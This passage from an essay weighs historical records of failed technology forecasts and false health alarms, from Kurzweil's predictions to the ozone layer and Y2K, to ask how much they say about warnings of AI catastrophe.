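Some of the disagreement is about what to count as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers rated these as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half credit for a sentence whose more interesting claim was wrong. A grader who required the whole sentence to be right would have given him none. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, if one mistaken assumption makes several later statements false.

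Vague wording leaves even more to the grader. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Anyone can check the first against measurements, and it was about ten parts per million too high. The second could be right or wrong depending on how strictly the grader interprets "reliable".

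Muehlhauser surveyed the research to find out how far forecasts that look ten or more years ahead can be trusted. He found only a few studies that had scored large collections of forecasts, and thought they all had serious limitations. He then paid for a new study, which was also hard to learn from. Karnofsky reports overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent for two of the papers in the survey, though he had read only their abstracts. A reader can't tell which result is more impressive without knowing how hard the forecasts were.

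Suppose that 45 of 100 forecasts come true. If well-informed people at the time would have given each a 10 per cent chance, they would have expected about 10 successes, and the forecaster had remarkable foresight. If they would have given each an 80 per cent chance, the forecaster did much worse than someone who repeated what everybody thought. A coin toss is the right comparison only for a question with two equally likely answers. Asimov had to think of telephone screens himself, and most of the detailed predictions a person could make about life fifty years ahead would turn out false, so it is a mistake to call 45 per cent worse than a coin toss.

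Nobody asked well-informed people in 1967 what they thought of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, so we can't compare the forecasts with their views. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his studies of political forecasting. He gave people questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so he could compare their answers with random guessing. People often cite his results as showing that the accuracy of expert predictions declines towards chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy did decline, but by less than he had assumed.

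The second step of the argument against AI risk is that failures like those on the lists are typical. These records partly support that. More than half of the long-range technology predictions that people have scored turned out wrong, and the forecasters were often far too confident. The records don't show that nearly all predictions fail, unless one takes a handful of futurists as typical and grades them as Luu did. They also provide little evidence about warnings, since most of the predictions were about what people would invent.

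### "Within a generation"

Forecasts about AI have a worse reputation. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

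In a separate study, Muehlhauser (2016) checked many early AI forecasts in their original context. He concluded that hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence, Simon said that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He was describing which jobs would be profitable to automate, and did not expect human workers to become useless. The context makes the prediction less extreme, but it still failed, because the machines of 1980 could not do most human work at any price.

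The most extravagant quotation may be as doubtful as the ones about patents and home computers. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, was not careful. He misspelled the name of the robot the article was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months, when according to a later historian it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled that at the time he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find any record of him saying so before 1981.

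A survey from 1972 is better evidence of what researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. Most were too optimistic, but nearly three-quarters did not expect it within 20 years, and the largest group correctly expected it to take more than 50. Books of failed predictions also leave out sound doubts like those of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the optimism at its height. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive, though he isn't confident.

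*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contains the largest early count of dated AI predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if someone had given a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years or more. A third of the experts (21 of 62) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts, which gives some support to the common joke that AI is always twenty years away. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespans Armstrong and Sotala could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death, so the figures do not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

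Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala thought it damning that these looked so much like the rest. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failures were bound to come mostly from people who predicted short waits. A prediction made in 1970 that AI would take 20 years could have failed by 2012, but one that said 60 years could not. The lack of successes among the fifteen is no stronger as evidence, because no prediction can count as a success until human-level AI arrives. Even if one of the other 80 forecasters had named exactly the right year, that prediction could not have been counted as correct in 2012.

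AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reports that the analysis contained errors, which cast doubt on the similarity between experts and non-experts. It still concludes that published dates are probably too early, by up to a few decades, because optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers and near dates are more likely to be published. Readers therefore have good reason to add some years to an enthusiast's date, but doing the same to the forecasts in the next test would have been a mistake.

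### Too cautious about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They gave probabilities for precisely worded questions, which avoids most of the problems with grading Asimov or Kurzweil. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

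Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on the four questions about AI's test scores.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

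The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios together gives a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. That overstates the evidence, because the four surprises probably had a common cause in language models improving faster than people expected. The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but that doesn't make them good forecasters of AI.

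The same forecasters overestimated progress in clean energy. In the median forecast, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Both groups had underestimated progress on the olympiad, so the direction of their errors on one technology doesn't predict the direction on another.

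Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat extending the trend. This is consistent with Albright's advice to look for sustained trends, but extending a trend is less useful for forecasting something that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe.

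The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views of the distant future to trust, but the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction, were all close to zero. So neither the experts' better results on AI progress nor the superforecasters' general reputation shows whether people who worry more about extinction are right. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

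The institute polled another panel in April and May 2026 and published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Within months AI had gone far beyond olympiad problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. The release included a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. A machine can be brilliant at mathematics and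 still be worse than a good lawyer or manager, so these results don't refute the panel's dates. But the 2022 forecasters underrated AI in mathematics, among other things, and anyone relying on the 2026 dates should allow for the same mistake.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between progress that comes from steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, and progress that depends on new insights, which they can't. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. If human-level AI also depends on new insights, AI may now supply some of them, which could make human-level AI arrive sooner.

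## How often have warnings about new technology been false alarms?

Nobody has counted all the warnings about new technology, so nobody knows what share were false alarms. Two partial counts give very different figures. In one, researchers examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. In the other, a sociologist followed up 31 health scares from 1948 to 1971 and judged 13 mistaken.

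### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies of hazards that governments had ignored until the harm was done. The editors had also asked industry representatives for cases where a government had acted on a danger that didn't exist, but received no suitable examples. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves. Under the precautionary principle, governments may restrict something they suspect is harmful before the science is settled. A common objection is that this leads governments to regulate many harmless things, and Hansen and Tickner wanted to test it.

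Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Four works supplied most of the cases. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against recent reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or by national agencies if there were no international reviews. They used individual journal articles only when there were no reviews of either kind.

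They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" if the authorities suspected a risk and took measures against it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence begins at 67 per cent on the scale they borrowed from climate science. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but a decision to study the risk further did not.

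| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

An earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), identified the same four false positives.

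Only two of the four cases are about technology. One is saccharin, an artificial sweetener. The United States required warning labels on it in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, but most scientists now agree that it doesn't have this effect in people. The other is food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The FDA approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s, by which time the World Health Organization had found such food safe to eat.

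The remaining two were warnings about disease. The US Department of Agriculture arranged for farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected southern corn leaf blight to ruin a second harvest. The blight returned but was much milder, probably because of the weather.

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it". The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December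 officials had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was clearly wrong on the evidence he had, but they fault the way he reached it, because dissenting views got too little attention. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

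### How firm is the figure of four?

Eleven of the 88 cases could not count as false positives, even if the alarm was mistaken, because no government had acted on it. They include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, but the scare did not count because health agencies had never stopped recommending the vaccine. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but a count of mistaken alarms should include the MMR scare. Not all eleven alarms were false. One was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious infections.

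The verdicts give a rough range for the false-alarm rate, excluding the 13 cases that depended on trade-offs or on which risks to consider. Of the 32 settled cases, 4 were false alarms, or 12.5 per cent. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the figure would be 15 of 43, or 35 per cent. If all 32 undecided risks also turned out not to exist, it would be 47 of 75, or 63 per cent.

Some of the 28 "real" risks are also open to question. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but objected that Hansen and colleagues had called many highly uncertain risks real. They had, for example, treated ambiguous statistical links as proven causes and regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such criteria, which might explain why they found so few false positives. The table lists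 monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, but Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, calls the early studies that blamed it for "Chinese restaurant syndrome" dubious.

A risk could also count as real even if people had greatly exaggerated it, so someone who predicted a catastrophe would count as right if only minor harm followed. Acid rain is on the list because it had damaged some sensitive forests in the eastern United States, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. The federal research programme that reported this damage in 1996 also said that most forests were not known to be affected.

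Whether a warning counts as a false alarm can depend on the standard of proof, as the case of cyclamate, another sweetener, shows. In October 1969 Jacqueline Verrett, an FDA scientist, said on television that it had deformed chicken embryos. Two weeks later a manufacturer released a study in which 8 of 80 rats fed large amounts of cyclamate mixed with saccharin had developed bladder tumours, and the government banned cyclamate from ordinary food and drink. Mazur and Jacobson (1999), in *Looking Back*, reported that about twenty further feeding studies had found no cancer, that two attempts to repeat the original result had failed, and that an FDA official had said "we made a mistake". More than 50 countries allowed the sweetener.

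Mazur and Jacobson concluded that cyclamate does not cause the cancer or birth defects people once feared. Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. The two verdicts are compatible, because new suspicions had arisen as the old ones faded, including shrunken testicles in animals and raised blood pressure. Mazur and Jacobson write that cyclamate's defenders see each new suspicion as one more to refute, while its critics think the next one might prove correct. If a warning counts as a false alarm only when no suspicion is left, there will be very few false alarms. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

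The choice of cases, on the other hand, probably makes false alarms look more common than they are. Critics of regulation had good reason to pick their clearest examples of needless alarm, yet nearly a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks by Hansen and Tickner's criteria. But the critics did not always mean that a risk was imaginary. Twenty-eight of the cases appear on a list from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), a group that campaigns against what it considers baseless health scares. ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* includes some cases in which people had exaggerated a very small risk or had not weighed it against a product's benefits. In those cases, evidence that the risk exists does not show that the critics were wrong.

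Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", meaning real hazards that governments failed to act on. But they counted only the false positives. The European Environment Agency chose its cases of ignored hazards because governments had ignored them, so those cases give no rate to compare with. The agency also favours precaution, as the title of its series, *Late lessons from early warnings*, suggests. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the 88 cases differently. Their study is good evidence that critics call too many regulations needless, but it doesn't give a base rate for warnings in general.

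### Mazur's thirty-one health scares

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, came closer to measuring how often warnings were false alarms. He used cases that Edward Lawless and his team had collected for another purpose. In the 1970s, Lawless's team identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about technology alarmed part of the public. They studied 45 in detail, which they meant to be representative, although they followed no strict criteria. They left out routine accidents and most dangers at work.

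Mazur judged 31 health warnings from Lawless's 1977 collection with about 30 more years of evidence. According to the *Resources* review of *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 were valid and 13 (42 per cent) were false alarms. Lawless chose his cases before the outcomes of many of them could be known, so his selection could depend much less on outcomes than that of someone compiling failed predictions for a humorous book.

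Earlier, an imaginary reader wondered whether 90 or 30 per cent of 10,000 warnings were false. If Mazur's cases were a random draw from those warnings, they would favour the 30 per cent figure by about a billion to one. Even then, with only 31 cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from a quarter to three-fifths. And the cases were not a random draw. Scares that faded within a week and warnings that never made the news are probably missing. Still, the result is very hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all warnings are false.

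Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished the true warnings from the false ones at the time. Warnings were more often valid if they came from ordinary scientific research at a recognised institution than if they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to be valid if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health threats. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to publicise were just as likely to be true as the rest.

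These tendencies come from a small sample and have important exceptions. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned of the harm that DDT and other pesticides did to wildlife, fails both tests. Carson wrote as a journalist, not a research scientist, and her readers remembered recent scares about contaminated cranberries and the drug thalidomide. The signs are also hard to apply to AI risk, because researchers can't observe a catastrophe in a laboratory beforehand the way they could test a sweetener on rats.

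*Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001) compares two American protest movements of the 1950s. One, mostly on the political right, opposed adding fluoride to drinking water, which was done to protect teeth. The other, mostly on the left, opposed testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Both objected that distant leaders were exposing whole populations to low doses of something known to be dangerous at high doses, and both feared cancer above all. Mazur calls their arguments "so similar as to be virtually interchangeable".

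People warned that fluoride in drinking water and fallout from nuclear tests would cause cancer. More than 50 studies have compared cancer rates with fluoride levels in drinking water, and expert panels found no credible evidence of a link. But fallout did cause cancers, particularly of the thyroid. Anyone who dismissed the warnings about fallout because they sounded like the panic about fluoride would have been wrong.

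The opponents of fluoride were also right about some things. Fluoride stains some people's teeth, and Mazur thinks health officials were reckless to promote it nationally in 1950, five years into a ten-year trial. The dispute is now about children's intelligence. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that fluoride at about twice the level recommended for American drinking water is associated with lower IQ in children.

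### Leaded petrol and asbestos

Mazur's method cannot find warnings that drew no public attention at the time. A reviewer in *Choice* noted that nobody has done a comparable study of unheeded warnings that later proved true. These are known only from individual cases, which people remember because the harm was so great.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. The US surgeon general held a conference the following May, where an industry executive described the additive as a gift of God. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned the conference that lead poisoning would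 develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public and the government noticed.

The surgeon general appointed a committee, which examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. It reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but it asked for further research at public expense. Instead, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research for the next forty years. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

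Asbestos drew warnings as early as 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was harming workers and that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who said he was the only survivor of a group of men from the same workroom. By 1918 some North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British survey published in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the workers examined. Britain introduced dust rules the next year but enforced them weakly.

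Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. More than 2,000 people there still die each year of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, often decades after they breathed in the dust. With both asbestos and lead, the warning was specific and some people were already ill, but the wider harm built up slowly while companies profited. A list of failed predictions would have been a poor guide for the surgeon general in 1925, who had some evidence about lead and needed more.

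### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich's warning of famine was specific enough to be clearly proved wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, in countries including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the average person now has more to eat.

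Ehrlich was especially pessimistic about India, which he thought could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972, mainly because farmers planted short, high-yielding varieties descended from those the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico. Birth rates also fell in most of the world.

Borlaug began his work in Mexico in 1944, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat in 1966, two years before Ehrlich's book came out. These dates don't support the defence that warnings like his prompted the work that prevented the famines. Ehrlich had also written that no crash programme could prevent the deaths, so the success of one would prove him wrong even if such warnings had prompted it. He projected population growth forward but badly underestimated how farmers, scientists and parents would respond. People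 who forecast an AI catastrophe could make the same mistake if they assume that nobody will react as the danger becomes clearer.

### The ozone layer and the year 2000 bug

Warnings can also fail to come true because people acted on them. Such warnings are easy to mistake for false alarms, since in both cases the predicted disaster did not happen.

The ozone layer is the best-documented example. Around 1930, Midgley and his colleagues introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe gases for refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone there, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it takes an oxygen atom from one, loses it, and is then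 free to react with another.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Ozone depletion is one of the 88 cases that critics presented as needless alarm, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk.

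Scientists could not observe a world in which people kept using CFCs, but they could test each part of the explanation for ozone loss. They measured chlorine in the stratosphere, found ozone disappearing where reactive chlorine was abundant, and saw the loss slow as chlorine levels fell. In a simulation that NASA scientists published in 2009, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 without the controls.

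The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault. When the date came, only scattered problems occurred. Some monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear plants, for example, without endangering anyone. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

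Sceptics point out that countries and businesses that did little to prepare for the Y2K bug also fared well. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and had no more trouble. About 1.5 million small American businesses had reportedly made no preparations, but only about 40 businesses called the US Small Business Administration with computer problems on the first working day of 2000.

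Comparing people who acted on the warning with people who didn't is the right kind of evidence, but the countries that did little may have had less to fix. Some had computerised late and so had fewer old programs with two-digit dates, and others depended less on computers. Much of their software also came from Western suppliers who had already corrected it. Small businesses that bought standard software benefited from suppliers' corrections too, and they could often deal with a fault after it appeared. A bank or pension agency that ran its own decades-old programs couldn't safely wait for faults to appear.

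The Y2K bug was a real danger. Engineers could test a system by setting its clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, and some systems failed. The repairs therefore probably prevented serious failures in large organisations. But the predictions of general collapse were exaggerated, and a good deal of the money spent on the problem was wasted.

Anyone who says that a harm was averted should have to show that the danger existed and that people's actions removed it. Without that requirement, the students of the Great Pyramid could claim that their prayers had saved the world nine times. People who compile failed predictions should also check whether anyone acted on a warning before they call it false. Mazur avoided this problem by asking whether each hazard was real, rather than whether the predicted harm had occurred.

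### Coffee houses, weavers and Dungeons & Dragons

Some of the warnings that people now laugh at were partly right. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 goes through warnings that sceptics mock when arguing against AI risk, such as that coffee shops would destroy the social order, that machines would put textile workers out of work, and that writing would weaken the memory. In algon33's view, all these things happened. People failed to foresee the benefits, which algon33 thinks were greater than the harm, but "much ruin did happen".

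The post gives no evidence for this, but the history of coffee houses and weaving partly supports it. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people used them to spread sedition, but he backed down within days. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café, two days before the storming of the Bastille. People did plan revolution in coffee houses, but coffee did not cause France's debts and bread shortages. In Britain the number of handloom cotton weavers fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to around 40,000 in 1850, and their wages collapsed. Weavers were right to fear for their trade, but machines did not leave the whole country without work, because the cotton factories and other industries hired many more people.

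Readers of the post objected to other examples. The panic over the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons was about children turning to Satanism, and algon33 had counted it as partly correct because hardly anyone now minds a devil or an orc as the hero of a story. One reader replied that having an orc hero is not Satanism, which remains a niche religion, and that legalising gay marriage had not led to legal bestiality, though some opponents had predicted it would. Another thought that many of the people giving these warnings had mistaken milestones for causes. In this reader's view, countries legalised gay marriage because attitudes to sex had already been changing for decades.

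The disagreement is largely about how to grade a vague prediction, as it was with Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. "Coffee shops will destroy the social order" is correct if it only requires that a revolutionary once met in one, but false if it means that society would collapse. A fair test would be whether the harm people described at the time happened on anything like the scale they expected.

Whether a warning counts as a false alarm also depends on one's values. As algon33 observes, people in earlier times might think our lives much poorer than theirs, because we seldom recite poetry or sing together and our children no longer roam alone. Someone who cared about those things could say the warnings came true, while most people today would call them false alarms. Differences in values matter less for AI risk, since almost everyone would consider the deaths of most people a disaster. All of algon33's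 examples were predictions of moral or social decline, which another reader distinguished from predictions of an apocalypse. The examples show that old warnings were often less foolish than the lists suggest, but they provide little evidence about warnings of extinction.

### Why do people keep raising the alarm?

Lewis and Andreessen pointed to the attention and money people can gain by raising alarm. Sceptics can also draw on several explanations from economists and psychologists.

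In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the economic historian Joel Mokyr and co-authors Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth describe how people since the Industrial Revolution have repeatedly feared that machines would cause lasting unemployment or make work dehumanising. Mokyr and his colleagues argue that the fears of lasting mass unemployment proved wrong, though they stress that the disruption was long and painful for many workers. Their explanation is that people can see which jobs a machine will replace but can't picture jobs and products that don't exist yet. This accounts well for fears about jobs, but not for fears about poisons or about losing control of a technology.

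In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler look at complaints that technology corrupts the young, and examine whether people's own experience of a technology affects how dangerous they think it is for the next generation. As the title suggests, people may be suspicious of whatever was missing from their own childhood, which would explain why the concern has moved from radio to television to smartphones. Protzko and Schooler state that they make no claim about whether any of these technologies is harmful. Their explanation also fits worried parents better than AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades building the technology he warns about.

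In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how concern about novels, radio and smartphones followed much the same course. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for an answer. The scientists start almost from the beginning, because they have no theory that would let them build on research into earlier technologies. Before they reach a firm conclusion, a newer technology becomes popular and attention moves to that. In 1941, for example, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Within a generation, researchers were asking similar questions about television.

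Orben's cycle helps the sceptics because it explains how alarm can keep returning whether or not there is any danger. But it also undermines an inference they often make, that a technology was harmless if people stopped worrying about it. People may have stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, without anyone having shown that radio was harmless.

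## Which past warnings are a fair comparison for AI?

Allan Mazur judged 13 of 31 health scares to be false alarms. Students of the Great Pyramid expected the world to end in nine different years, and all nine years passed safely. Applying such figures to AI requires deciding what kind of warning AI risk is, and the result depends mostly on that decision. The closest matches are warnings from scientists who feared that work in their own field could do enormous harm. There are too few of these warnings for a reliable base rate, but they show how people can investigate such a fear.

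### One case, many classes

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten but helps nine consumptives in ten. Both figures could be true, but John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, would reach opposite conclusions about whether to go depending on which he used. If consumptive Englishmen are rare enough, the figures are compatible with Madeira helping all or none of them.

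Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the figures don't show which class to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects some theories that define probability as a degree of belief, among others, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. His partial solution is to make every probability relative to a condition. Smith then has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability of benefiting. That explains what the figures mean, but Hájek concedes that Smith still has to choose which one to act on.

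The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. Cases in a narrower class are more alike, but there are fewer of them. There have been thousands of warnings about new technologies, from bicycles to hydrogen bombs, but perhaps half a dozen in which a technology's builders warned that it could kill everyone.

The problem is less serious for people who make many predictions. An insurer can check its figures against thousands of drivers and correct them for any group where they are wrong. But *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* concedes that statistical tools of this kind cannot settle an individual case, and AI is an individual case.

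Our view of climate science can depend heavily on which comparison we choose. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* points out that if we class climate scientists as mainstream scientists, who are usually right, we can dismiss sceptics' arguments without examining them. A sceptic could class the same findings as forecasts of environmental ruin, like Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine, and dismiss them just as quickly.

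### The dispute over the outside view

People can judge a case by how similar cases turned out, which is called the outside view, or by reasoning from the details of the case itself, which is called the inside view. The outside view did better in some well-known experiments on everyday tasks. In one, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students who expected to complete an essay ten days early completed it one day early, which was also what they remembered doing in the past.

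Forecasting tournaments provide evidence on harder questions. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a computer model to recognise when forecasters compared a case with similar ones. One question, for example, was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster speculated about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. (North Korea launched one on 2 October, two days after the question closed.)

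Forecasters who made more use of comparison classes tended to be more accurate. Across 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, the correlation was 0.32, higher than for any other feature of the writing that the researchers measured. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Good forecasters also wrote more, so the correlation doesn't show that comparing cases made them accurate. But a randomised experiment in the same tournaments also suggests that comparing cases helps. Training that took an hour at most, and included lessons on comparison classes, improved accuracy by 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year.

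These results apply less to AI risk than to missile launches. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 per cent. An AI catastrophe has no precedent and may be decades away, and many forecasters put its probability below 10 per cent. Karvetski and colleagues also warn that a crude reference class, which groups cases that do not belong together, can produce worse forecasts than insight into the particular case.

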